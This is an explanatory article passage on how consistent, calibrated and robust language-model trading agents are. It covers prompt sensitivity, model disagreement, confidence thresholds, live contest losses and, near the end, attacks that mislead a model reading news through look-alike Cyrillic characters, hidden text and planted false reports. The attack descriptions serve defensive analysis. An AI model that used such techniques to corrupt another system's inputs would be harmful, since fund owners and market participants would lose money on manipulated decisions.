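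The measured agreement rate also depends on the number of runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of a system that returns one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43%. In the paper's own tests on older models, Claude Opus 4 gave the same decision in all three runs on 72% of the transaction alerts and 64% of the data errors. Qwen2.5 7B had rates of 100% and 94% on the harder test of eight runs.

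Some of that agreement may be artificial, because Khatchadourian's software recorded a default decision whenever it couldn't find a valid one in the reply. Several failed runs would therefore count as agreement. Such failures can be common. *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) reports that one setup, which reasoned before answering, hit its 2,500-token limit in 118 of 119 replies. An operator who treats a missing label as "hold" could mistake repeated failures for cautious and very consistent decisions.

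A model can also reach the same decision from different evidence. In one data-error case in *DFAH-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes in all three runs. Two runs found a record of 50 similar cases, but the other worded the search slightly differently and found nothing. All three passed the case to a person. On average across all cases, only 45.0% of Sonnet 5's runs and 51.5% of Terra's exactly followed the most common sequence of steps, including what they searched for and found. Many of these differences are harmless, such as a differently worded note to a colleague. But a trading agent that searches for its own news could miss an important report because it worded a search slightly differently.

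A single changed decision can also change later ones. If one run buys a share on Monday and another does nothing, the two hold different positions on Tuesday, so the model receives different information and may choose differently again. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) describes this cascade and measures it by rerunning commercial models five times on a year of Bitcoin trading. A system that labels each headline separately, like the one Rizvani and colleagues built, avoids the cascade in its judgements because the model isn't shown earlier trades.

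### Rewording the prompt

Judgements can also change when operators edit their prompts. In the PhraseBank tests described in the previous section, asking GPT-4.1 for a line of reasoning before the label lowered its accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, so at least 9.3% of the labels changed. The true share was probably higher, because any labels that changed from wrong to right would have partly offset the drop in accuracy.

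Irrelevant information can also affect the answers. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for the probability of various moves in a share price and added a note from the person asking. One mentioned a coffee that morning, and another a phone battery at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the model's answers contradict one another significantly more, by a measure explained below, and the worst raised that measure roughly tenfold. The notes with the largest effects were one that expressed optimism and one that offered an uninformed guess of 70%. Customers who write their own instructions for a trading agent could easily include such remarks. One of the harmful notes said that the person had 10% of their savings in the company, which a customer might reasonably think the agent should know.

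Small changes to the news can also change the judgement. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested a Gemini model on the false 2013 tweet about the White House. The model sold in 28% of decisions, and most of the other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers changed one name in the tweet, the model sold in 96% of decisions. It seems to have recognised the original tweet from its training data rather than judged whether the claim was plausible.

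Wording mattered less in another test in the same study, which varied both the headline and the prompt. For every combination, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in at least 20. Decisions may therefore be fairly stable across wordings when the news is strong, and depend more on wording when it is milder.

### Changing the model version

Commercial providers regularly replace their models, and an operator may have to switch when a provider withdraws an old version. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B for most of their experiments partly because anyone can keep a copy and repeat the work. They cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in March and June 2023. The answers to some kinds of question changed substantially in those three months, but the study didn't test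 financial news.

Two versions of a model can have similar accuracy and still label many sentences differently. GPT-4o and the later GPT-4.1 matched the human labels on 77.4% and 76.5% of the PhraseBank sentences. They could have disagreed on anywhere from about 1% of the sentences, if they made almost the same mistakes, to 46%, if they never made a mistake on the same sentence. An operator who compares only the accuracy figures can't tell where in that range the disagreement falls, and each changed label could change a trade.

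A service can also change while the model's name stays the same. According to Khatchadourian and Franco, Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a software fault had caused random errors in Claude's output, but only at certain batch sizes. A test before launch could easily miss such a fault.

A sensible precaution is to keep a set of past headlines, run them through both versions of the model and count the decisions that change. Khatchadourian recommends changing one component at a time and specifying beforehand which decisions should stay the same. Ideally, the headlines should be newer than both versions' training data, to avoid look-ahead bias.

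### Six models, one headline

Different companies' models can also judge the same news differently. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, gave 133,867 headlines from 2023 and 2024 to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, and to the OpenAI model that Microsoft uses in Copilot. Each model rated each headline as good, bad or unknown for the share price over the next day, week and month, and gave a score from 0 to 100 and a brief explanation.

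One headline reported that AMC, the cinema chain, was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and would license its brand there instead. Four models rated this good for the next day because it would raise cash or make the company more flexible. OpenAI's and Google's models rated it bad because AMC would lose revenue. Both explanations are reasonable, but a system that bought on "good" and sold on "bad" would have made opposite trades depending on whose model it used.

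On average, the six models' next-day labels varied less than they would if five models answered "good" and one answered "unknown". But for a quarter of the headlines, the labels varied at least as much as they would if three models answered "good" and three answered "unknown". The models disagreed more about negative news and about news released overnight, which made up 80% of the sample. They disagreed less about headlines with long or complex wording, perhaps because these contain more detail. All six models were trained on data from before November 2023, so newer ones may agree more or less often.

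Some models may have filled in their answers for different periods by following the order of the labels in the prompt. The prompt asks for a table with one row per period, and lists the permitted labels in the order good, bad, unknown. For the AMC headline, three of the six models gave the labels in that same order for the next day, week and month. The average scores for the whole sample follow the same pattern, at about 65, 47 and 55. It is hard to see why news would usually help a share the next day, hurt it the next week and then become less harmful. If some models did follow the label order, the layout of the prompt caused much of the disagreement about the next week, which Cheng and colleagues report as the largest. They could check by listing the labels in a different order.

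Cheng and colleagues argue that the disagreement comes from differences in reasoning. They took the 1,000 headlines with the most disagreement in each year, extracted a cause and an effect from every explanation, and found that the causes and effects were less alike when two models gave different labels. But they would be less alike even if the labels were random, because the prompt asks for the explanation after the label, and a justification for "good" differs from one for "bad". Their finding that the companies' models tend towards different labels is more convincing, because random errors wouldn't produce such a pattern. When the cause was corporate governance, for instance, OpenAI's model more often answered "good", while Anthropic's and Google's more often answered "unknown".

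Disagreement between the models didn't predict the next day's return on its own, but an increase of one standard deviation in disagreement predicted a return 0.12% lower over the rest of the week and 0.33% lower over the rest of the month. Cheng and colleagues explain this with the economist Edward Miller's theory that when investors disagree and betting against a share is difficult, optimists push the price too high and it later falls. Trading also increased. They report a 2.24% rise in the next day's volume, but they divided the effect by the standard deviation of volume. Their coefficients imply that about 4.6% more shares changed hands.

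An ambiguous headline would divide people and models alike, so these results don't by themselves show that language models caused the disagreement among investors. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at periods when ChatGPT was unavailable, and found that the link with returns over the rest of the week was 67% weaker. This suggests that some investors were trading on its answers. But outages may be more common on busy days, when markets could also behave differently.

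Newer models can differ even more on particular news items. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, one false tweet about the drug maker Lilly led Gemini to sell in 97% of decisions, DeepSeek in 25% and GPT-5.6 Luna in none. All three sold every time after reading a false press release. An operator could combine several models to reduce dependence on one supplier, but that helps only if the models don't make the same mistake.

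### Answers that contradict one another

A model can give the same answer every time and still contradict itself when someone asks a related question. Andrews and Sarkar measured this by treating the model's probabilities as betting odds. The probabilities are inconsistent if and only if someone could combine bets at those odds to guarantee a profit. Such a combination is called a *Dutch book*. The test doesn't require knowing the outcome, so it also works for events that nobody can check yet.

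In one example, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share would fall by up to one standard deviation the next day. Asked separately, it gave 0.3833 for a rise of less than one standard deviation. These add up to 0.7833, but when asked for the probability that the share would do either, the model gave 0.8167.

A bettor can profit from the difference by staking a third of a unit on each of the two parts and a third against the whole. The two bets on the parts cost 0.2611, and selling the bet on the whole brings in 0.2722.

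| What the share does | Result on the two parts | Result on the whole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves within the range | +0.0722 | −0.0611 | +0.0111 |
| Moves outside the range | −0.2611 | +0.2722 | +0.0111 |

The bettor gains about 0.011 per unit staked whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar compute the set of bets with the highest guaranteed profit and use that profit to measure inconsistency. The profit also equals the size of the smallest correction that would make the answers consistent, where size means the largest change to any single probability. Here, raising the two smaller probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the large one by the same amount would make the answers consistent.

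One study tested 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date, with 14 questions about the next day's return for each. The models saw the previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name, and answered every question in a separate session. The average profit that a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistencies among a model's probabilities ranged from 0.002067 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the Mistral model's answers consistent would typically require changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B gave the most consistent probabilities here, although its text was the least repeatable in IBM's test.

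Accuracy varied much less. The average squared error of the forecasts, where lower is better, ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, but a model that gave the same wrong forecast every time would be perfectly consistent.

GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became slightly more inconsistent when Andrews and Sarkar told it which company it was forecasting. When they also gave it a headline about the company, the increase was large and statistically significant, possibly because the model weighs the headline differently each time it answers a separate question. Step-by-step forecasting instructions also increased inconsistency, whereas a summary of how often each size of move had occurred reduced it. They ran these experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, which they had chosen partly because it seemed unusually consistent, so other models may respond differently.

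Contradictions matter little when a system only labels headlines, but they can cost money when it compares its probabilities with market prices. Suppose contracts on the two smaller ranges cost 0.405 and 0.385, and a contract on the whole range costs 0.80. With the probabilities from the example, the system would reject both smaller contracts as too expensive and buy the large one as underpriced. It would pay 0.80 for a payout it could have bought in two parts for 0.79.

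Averaging repeated answers reduced the inconsistency only slightly, because GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave the same answer. Asking about an event and its opposite together helped more, and asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed almost all the inconsistency. An operator can also group questions this way if it knows the related contracts in advance, but a system that receives questions one at a time would have to work out which others to ask.

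## How sure a system must be before it acts, and what mistakes cost

A model can give the same probability every time, and that probability can still be too low to act on. How high it must be depends on how much a correct trade earns, how much a wrong one loses and how much it costs to trade.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose that a system is right with probability p. A correct trade gains G, a wrong one loses L, and in both cases the system pays a cost c, which includes fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. The average result of a trade is then

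average result = p × G − (1 − p) × L − c

Doing nothing earns zero, so the system should act only when this average is above zero. Rearranging gives the threshold:

act only if p > (L + c) / (G + L)

Suppose a system is right 75% of the time, gains 1% when it is right, loses 1% when it is wrong and pays 0.2% per trade. Its break-even threshold is 1.2 / 2, or 60%, so it should trade. It earns an average of 0.30% per trade after costs.

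If one error in twenty loses 40%, perhaps because the system bought on a false takeover report, the average loss per error rises to (19 × 1% + 40%) / 20, or 2.95%.

| | Every error loses 1% | One error in twenty loses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Average loss per error | 1% | 2.95% |
| Accuracy needed to break even | 60% | 79.7% |
| Average result per trade | +0.30% | −0.19% |

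Accuracy is the same in both columns, so an accuracy figure alone can't show that a system is safe to run. A short trial may not show this either, because the large loss comes once in 80 trades on average, and there is a 53% chance that 50 trades will pass without one. A position cap limits the size of the large loss, but the average trade still loses money.

Costs matter most when the expected price move is small. With the same 0.2% cost, a system that gains or loses 5% per trade needs to be right only 52% of the time to break even, but one that gains or loses 0.25% needs to be right 90% of the time. Zhang and Zhang calculate that a strategy earning 0.3% a day gains 113% over a year of 252 trading days, but only 65% if thinly traded shares add 0.1% a day in costs. They put the average extra cost at around 0.2% for the Russell 2000, an index of small American companies, over five days in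 October 2025.

The p in the formula is the probability that the trade makes money. A model's PhraseBank accuracy is therefore no use here.

The same formula applies to payments. If approving a $1,000 invoice automatically saves $2 of staff time, and a wrong payment loses the full $1,000, the system must be right 99.8% of the time. For a prediction-market contract that pays $1 if an event happens, the formula means the system should buy only if the event's probability is higher than the contract's price plus costs.

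### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The rule works only if p is calibrated. Suppose a model gives its confidence as 80% but is right 65% of the time. The threshold is 79.7% when the occasional 40% loss is included, so the system trades and loses an average of 0.58% per trade.

An operator can ask the model how confident it is, or read the probabilities it assigned to the possible labels. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating the two as interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other.

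A language model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates the rest of its text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a different kind of model for numerical work, objects that language models learn how people express confidence rather than how often those people are right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are correct. A filter that required 80% confidence would let nearly all of these models' answers through. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are often overconfident too, and that reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, can make their calibration worse.

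Token probabilities aren't always the better-calibrated measure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reached opposite conclusions, and finds that the result can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same. An operator therefore has to test both measures on the task at hand.

Operators can also correct a model's confidence without changing the model. *Temperature scaling* uses past cases to find a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. A *conformal* method returns a set of labels that should include the right one at a chosen rate, and the system can abstain when the set contains more than one label. A simpler option is to group past judgements by confidence and use each group's actual accuracy as p.

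### A test of confidence on news

Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, tested whether token probabilities can separate good judgements of news from bad ones. They asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, whether a news item was good or bad for a company's share price, and told it to answer A or B. They then calculated what they call *inner confidence*:

inner confidence = | P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) − 0.5 |

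If the model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.30, the fraction is 0.67 and the inner confidence is 0.17. The measure runs from 0, when the model is evenly split, to 0.5, when one letter has all the probability.

Limiting the answer to one letter avoids two problems. A model that can answer "rise" or "increase" splits its probability between words with the same meaning, which makes it look less certain. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the label depends on which reasoning it happened to write.

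The first experiment used 100,000 Reuters items, each about a single company. All were published between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. from October 2023 to December 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. Chen and colleagues compared each judgement with how the company's share price moved from open to close that day. They then sorted the judgements into five equal groups by inner confidence. Accuracy rose steadily from about 51% in the least confident group to 64.7% in the most confident.

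Those percentages probably overstate the model's ability to predict because, as in Kirtac and Germano's study, an article about a jump that has already happened counts as a correct forecast. Such articles are also easy to classify, so the most confident group may contain more of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that measuring from the time of publication would be more precise.

The model was poorly calibrated in Chen and colleagues' experiments, although they didn't set out to test this. When they repeated the experiment with small additions to the prompt, the model gave its chosen letter an average probability of about 98%, but even the most confident group in the original experiment was right only 64.7% of the time. An operator who used the raw probability as p would trade on almost everything. Chen and colleagues use only the ranking, which is still informative. If a correct trade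 gains 1%, a wrong one loses 1%, and each trade costs 0.2%, a system that used each group's past accuracy as p would trade on the most confident group and skip the least confident. It would earn about 0.09% per trade on the most confident group if that group's accuracy held up.

The second experiment handled timing better. Each morning a simulated portfolio bought shares with good overnight news at the opening price and sold short those with bad news, then closed every position at the end of the day. Each month, Chen and colleagues set the confidence cut-off at the level that had worked best over the previous three months. They repeated the exercise using the confidence the model stated in its answer.

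| News used | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All news | 39.6% | 4.24 |
| High inner confidence | 49.6% | 5.15 |
| Low inner confidence | −9.8% | −0.39 |
| High stated confidence | 40.8% | 3.71 |
| Low stated confidence | −3.6% | −0.11 |

Keeping only the high-confidence news, which dropped 18% of the items on average, raised the Sharpe ratio by about 20%. The low-confidence trades had no excess return statistically different from zero. Selecting by the model's stated confidence didn't help, partly because the stated values were so close together that they barely distinguished one item from another. The stated confidence also varied with the letter of the answer. When the model classified the same item repeatedly and gave different answers, it stated a confidence 0.034 higher on average after an A than after a B.

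None of these returns allow for trading costs. The high-confidence portfolio earned about 0.2% per trading day while buying and selling some 480 shares, so daily costs of 0.2% of its capital would have wiped out the profit. Its Sharpe ratio was 5.0 among smaller companies but only 2.4 among larger ones, whose shares are cheaper to trade. The difference between high and low confidence is therefore more convincing than the size of the profits.

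### Choosing when to abstain

A system that abstains when its confidence is low makes fewer mistakes but handles fewer cases. The share of cases it acts on is its *coverage*. Suppose a model judges 1,000 headlines. As before, a correct trade gains 1%, a wrong one loses 1%, and every trade costs 0.2%. The model is correct on 75% of the 200 headlines it is most confident about, 62% of the next 300 and 52% of the remaining 500.

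| Headlines acted on | Coverage | Wrong actions | Total result, as a share of one stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 200 | 20% | 25.0% | +60% |
| Most confident 500 | 50% | 32.8% | +72% |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 40.4% | −8% |

The strictest cut-off gives the fewest mistakes but not the highest profit, because the middle group is still right slightly more often than the required 60%. If one error in twenty lost 40%, the system shouldn't act on any of these headlines.

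Abstaining can also be costly. If a person has to review the case, the price may move in the meantime. If a system already holds a share and abstains on an unclear warning about the company, it keeps the share and loses money if the warning was right.

Language models don't reliably abstain without outside help. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that they can state their confidence and still fail to use it when deciding whether to answer, and studies whether prompts that spell out the rewards and penalties help. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, saw something similar in agents that traded with borrowed money. An exchange forcibly closes, or *liquidates*, such a position if the price moves too far against it. The operators asked the agents to state how far away the liquidation price was before opening a position. The agents did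 so in 45% of cases but chose the same position sizes anyway. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated more often (5.8% compared with 1.2%), probably because the agents mentioned it when they were already making an aggressive trade. Having ordinary software compare the probability with the threshold, and block the order if it falls short, is safer.

A system can abstain for reasons other than low confidence. Shasharina and Johnsen send a headline to a second language model whenever it contrasts two claims or mixes news about the company with news about the market, even if the first model is confident. A confidence filter would have missed FinBERT's confident misreading of their invented Nvidia headline. An operator could instead send headlines that meet either condition to a person.

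### Rare events and planted text

Calibration measured mostly on ordinary news can hide errors on rare events. If an operator tests a system on 10,000 headlines and the model is confidently wrong about all ten that report a sudden disaster, overall accuracy drops by only 0.1 percentage points. That drop is easy to miss, yet those ten headlines could include all the 40% losses. Testing the ten separately wouldn't show that the model is reliable on such events, because even if it judged all of them correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

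*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* also cites evidence that a model gets worse at assessing its own answers when the inputs change. Temperature scaling and the usual conformal methods don't solve this, because they rely on past cases and on new ones being similar.

If someone plants a clearly worded false report, the model will probably judge it confidently, and the label may even be right for the text, as it would have been for the false Associated Press tweet. But that confidence only covers what the report would mean for the share price if it were true. The p in the action rule must also include the chance that the report is false.

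Unverified claims can also raise inner confidence. GPT-4o's inner confidence averaged 0.480 when Chen and colleagues told it that analysts agreed about a company's prospects, and 0.476 when they told it that analysts disagreed. The scores are so tightly bunched that this small difference moved the average from the 59th to the 65th percentile of ordinary items. A list of words such as "clarity" and "conviction" had no significant effect. Chen and colleagues didn't test false reports, but someone could easily plant an article saying that analysts agree.

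High confidence can also come from memory. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the past daily returns of eleven stock indices, its inner confidence averaged more than 0.45 for almost exact answers and about 0.25 for answers that were further off. A confidence threshold tuned on news from before the training cutoff could therefore favour events the model remembers. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this in their news data, where average confidence was about the same in the years before and after the cutoff.

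### Trading with real money

Alpha Arena, a public contest run by the startup Nof1, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. Four of them had lost money when the first season ended on 3 November 2025. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reports gains of $2,232 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and $489 for DeepSeek, and losses of $6,267 for ChatGPT, $5,671 for Gemini, $4,531 for Grok and $3,081 for Claude. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the same gains but different losses, including $4,201 for Claude. By either account, the six models together lost 28% to 30% of their money.

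Misread news can't explain those losses. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models received only market data and the state of their own accounts.

Nof1 describes one trade in enough detail to apply the action rule. Claude bought Bitcoin at $108,026, planned to sell at $111,000 for a profit or $106,361 for a loss, and gave its confidence as 0.72. The possible gain was $2,974 per coin and the possible loss $1,665, so before trading costs, the trade was worth making if the chance of reaching the higher price first was above 36%. If 0.72 was a calibrated estimate of that chance, this was an excellent trade. A price that moved at random would also reach the higher price first 36% of the time, so Claude could profit on average only by predicting better than chance. The trade succeeded, but the position was worth about $67,000 on an account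 of roughly $10,000, so failure would have cost a tenth of the account.

Nof1's prompt tied the size of each position to the model's stated confidence, so an overconfident model would bet more on its mistakes. Before the season ended, Nof1 wrote that confidence seemed unrelated to performance. Qwen3, which usually reported the highest confidence, later finished first, and GPT-5, which usually reported the lowest, finished last. With six models and one short season, this could easily be coincidence. The ranking also doesn't show whether any one model's confident trades did better than its hesitant ones.

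In a later season, eight models traded American technology shares in four contests over two weeks. A Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that they lost about a third of their capital overall and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. ForkLog (2025) reports that Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests, so the other seven models had only two profitable results between them.

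Evidence from individual traders is much thinner. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, from May 2026, follows Jake Nesler, a software engineer who built a trading agent with Claude. The agent traded $100,000 of simulated money and gained about 7% in 30 days, compared with 4.5% for the S&P 500, but it was down by as much as 22% along the way. The only real money the article describes is about $30 on the prediction market Kalshi. The agent won about 60% of its bets on the price of Bitcoin and still lost all of that money. This could have happened if it paid more than 60 cents on average for contracts that pay a dollar, or if it bet more on the ones it lost. The article doesn't give the prices or sizes of the bets.

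Barton and colleagues' record is far larger, although it comes from the company that ran the agents. In February and March 2026, customers funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency, and agents traded 12 memecoins (highly speculative tokens) for 21 days. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so trades that could gain or lose 10% had to succeed 73% of the time to break even. The typical account apparently lost about half its value, yet customers withdrew 92% of the currency they had deposited. Both figures could be right if larger accounts did much better, but Barton and colleagues don't explain the difference.

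Their second group of agents traded from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Liquidations were 3.2% of the 6,400 closed positions but caused 74% of the gross losses. The invented example at the start of this section is similar, in that the 1.25% of trades that lose 40% cause 68% of the losses.

### Misreading, poor strategy, costs and luck

None of these live records measures how much money the models lost by misreading news. An operator could measure it by keeping every headline and label, correcting the wrong labels afterwards, and recalculating the trades with the same action rule. The difference in profit between the original and recalculated trades would be the cost of misreading.

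The records do contain misreadings of other inputs. In early versions of Alpha Arena, the prompt listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them in the opposite order despite explicit notes about the order, which would make a rising price look like a falling one. The error stopped when Nof1 reversed the list.

Poor strategy did more visible damage. Barton and colleagues' agents typically borrowed enough to hold positions five times their stake, whether the market was calm or volatile. Of the positions that were at least 3% ahead at some point in the first 24 hours, 49.3% still closed at a loss. The researchers estimate that selling automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points. About 60% of that improvement would have come from positions that ended in liquidation. Even so, none of the 16 exit rules they tested was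 profitable on average.

A correct forecast can still lead to a losing trade. ThinkAdvisor reports that ChatGPT predicted the direction of earnings estimates correctly 68% of the time in a benchmark for the last quarter of 2025. A trader who gets the direction right still loses money if the price already assumed a larger change.

Barton and colleagues' second group lost $217,000 over seven weeks at a standard fee, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. Fees therefore account for about a third of the loss, although real trading would have added costs that the simulation left out.

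Trading too often can also make a model's choices look worse than they are. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a replay of four prediction markets, an agent based on GPT-4.1 nano lost 2.77%, while one that traded at random lost 0.13%. But the GPT agent traded 25 times as many contracts. It lost 5.3 cents per contract, compared with 6.2 cents for the random agent, so its choices were slightly better than random. An agent that followed a simple fixed rule gained 1.67%, nearly all of it in the Bitcoin market.

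Luck is hard to rule out over a few weeks of trading. Barton and colleagues ran identical setups on schedules that differed by 15 minutes, and in one comparison, one setup lost $88 while the other gained $21. Public contests also make it easy to notice only the winners. The blog Flat Circle, cited by ThinkAdvisor, compared 11 contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two.

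More favourable results have the same problem. *StockBench* (2025) reports that, over four months, most of its models beat buying and holding, which returned 0.4%, and several gained more than 2%. *When Agents Trade* (2025) also concludes that agents can trade profitably in live markets, but one of its agent designs returned between −38.72% and +21.91% on Tesla shares, depending on which model it used. Such a gap does not necessarily mean that one model has better judgement, since Barton and colleagues found no measurable difference in decision quality when they replayed 416 recorded situations with three leading models. Zhang and Zhang recommend testing a strategy over at least one full market cycle, with both rising and falling prices, but none of these tests comes close to covering one.

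## Text altered or worded to mislead the machine reader

People can also cause misreadings on purpose, by preparing text that a language model reads differently from a person. They can replace letters in a company's name with others that look the same, add words that only the software receives, or choose wording that seems ordinary to a person but that the model misjudges. Someone who checks the text afterwards may see nothing wrong.

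Rizvani and colleagues built the trading system described in the first section to measure how much altered headlines would cost its owner. The system started with $1 million and traded Alphabet, Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Eli Lilly, JPMorgan and Exxon Mobil from February 2024 to April 2025. In each trial, they altered only the headlines about one company on one day. They repeated this for every company and every day with news, roughly 8,000 trials in all, and compared each final return with the 19.22% the system earned without an attack.

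### Look-alike characters

Some Cyrillic letters look just like Latin ones, but computers store them as different numbers. If an attacker swaps them into a company's name in a headline, the headline reads the same on screen, but the name no longer matches the one the software looks for, so the system can't work out which company the news is about.

When Nvidia's name contained look-alike letters, the system matched none of the nine headlines from 1 August 2024 to the company, compared with eight when the name was unaltered. The sentiment scores barely changed, but the system could no longer link them to a company. Over the whole test, it failed to match 5,957 of the 6,012 altered headlines (99.1%). About 600 of those would probably have failed anyway, because the system matched only 90.0% of unaltered headlines correctly.

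The attack lowered the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average, or $36,700. Rizvani and colleagues also report that it changed a trading decision in every trial. This is surprising, because the attack could have no effect if the system had already failed to match a company's only headline that day.

The paper's defence is a small program that turns Cyrillic look-alikes back into Latin letters before the matching step. It undid every substitution and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. But the program reverses the same list of letters that the attack used, so it was almost certain to work, and the paper gives no false-positive rate. The program would miss other look-alikes, such as a vertical bar in place of a lowercase L, and a rule that replaced every bar would damage genuine headlines that use one as a separator.

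Unicode, the standard that assigns the numbers, has a normalisation procedure that many programs apply to incoming text, but it doesn't solve this problem because it treats Cyrillic and Latin letters as different letters. An operator needs a separate list of look-alikes, or a rule that flags any word mixing two alphabets. Ordinary software could also alert somebody when matches fail, for example when a vendor's search for Nvidia returns nine items and the system can't match any of them. Rizvani and colleagues didn't test either check.

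### Text that only the model receives

Formatting can hide text on a web page from human readers. Rizvani and colleagues added a hidden short phrase of bad news to each headline, so a person would see the original headline while the model also received the phrase. The phrase gave false evidence but no instructions, so it was not a prompt injection.

The average score of the eight matched Nvidia headlines fell from 0.45 to −0.94. That lowers the seven-day score by about 0.20, and because the altered day stays in the average for a week, an attack on one day's headlines can affect a week of decisions. In the first section's invented example, where news had a weight of 0.1, a 0.20 drop would reduce the combined signal from 0.0345 to about 0.015, far below the threshold for buying.

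Over the whole test, the hidden phrase reversed 65.6% of FinBERT's labels. It lowered the final return in 77.3% of trials, and by 3.18 points on average.

The obvious defence is to give the model only the text that a person would see. Rizvani and colleagues examined four popular tools for collecting text from websites. One, newspaper3k, removed some hidden text, while Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept it. They didn't rerun the trading test with the hidden text removed, so nobody has measured how much of the loss this would prevent. Simple filters can also miss text that a page displays but that is too small or faint to read. Software could instead read the words from an image of the page, although Rizvani and colleagues cite research that found this unreliable too.

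They also want news vendors to store both the raw text of each headline and the version readers see. A trading system could then compare the two and hold back any headline where they differ. Some pages hide text for good reasons, such as labels for screen readers, so an operator would have to check how many genuine headlines this comparison blocks.

An attacker may not need to hide anything, since Wang and Saxena found that visible false reports changed their agent's decisions in 62% of attacked runs.

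### How much of the loss came from the altered headline

Both attacks had their worst result when they altered Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024. Each lowered the final return by 17.7 points, to about 1.5% after 14 months. When the look-alike attack altered Nvidia's headlines one day later, the final return rose by 4.58 points.

The Tesla trade can't have lost 17.7% of the starting capital by itself. The paper doesn't give the share of capital the system puts into each trade, but if it were a tenth, Tesla's share price would have to move by 177% to cause that loss.

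Most of the difference must have come from later trades. One changed trade can lead to others, as in the Bitcoin tests described earlier, although here it does so by changing the available cash, not what the model reads. If the attacked run skips Tesla, it may buy Microsoft with money that the normal run no longer has. Because of this *path dependence*, the final result depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the quality of each decision. A change in February 2024 had more than a year to affect later trades. Rizvani and colleagues describe this cascade, but count the whole difference as the cost of the attack.

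Path dependence would also explain why the two attacks had the same worst result, even though one removed the Tesla news and the other made it look terrible. If both attacks stopped the same purchase, the two runs would be identical from then on.

The size of the misreading is also a poor guide to the size of the loss. If the system counts a day without news as zero, dropping Nvidia's headlines of 1 August would lower the seven-day score by about 0.06, less than a third of the effect of the hidden phrase. Yet the look-alike attack caused larger losses on average across all trials.

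The average loss also seems far too large for one day's news about one company. News scores added 11.3 points to the return over the whole test, an average of about 0.003 points for each of up to 4,200 combinations of company and day. The average attack reduced the return by over a thousand times that amount.

If path dependence were purely random, gains and losses should roughly cancel out, but here the losses were clearly larger. The news may have been valuable. The 19.22% may also have been a lucky run, in which case almost any change to it, harmful or not, would tend to produce a more ordinary result. A placebo test that cancels one randomly chosen order in each run and measures how far the final return moves could help distinguish these explanations. Rizvani and colleagues report no such test. They could also measure profit only over the week in which the altered headlines affect the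 average, which would come much closer to the direct cost. Without either, the 3.67 and 3.18 points mainly show how sensitive this backtest is to small changes and are weak evidence of how much an attacker could cost a fund.

### Results on other models

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the tests with nine other models, using versions available in July and August 2025.

| Model | Headlines matched correctly, normal | Headlines matched correctly, look-alikes | Labels reversed by hidden text | Final return without attack |
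|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% | 15.8% |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86.4% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45.0% | 16.3% |
| 4o-mini-high | 94.4% | 35.7% | 80.7% | 16.1% |
| 4o-mini | 89.4% | 14.1% | 46.0% | 15.9% |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% | 15.2% |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9% | 11.2% | 85.0% | 19.5% |
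| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% | 19.2% |

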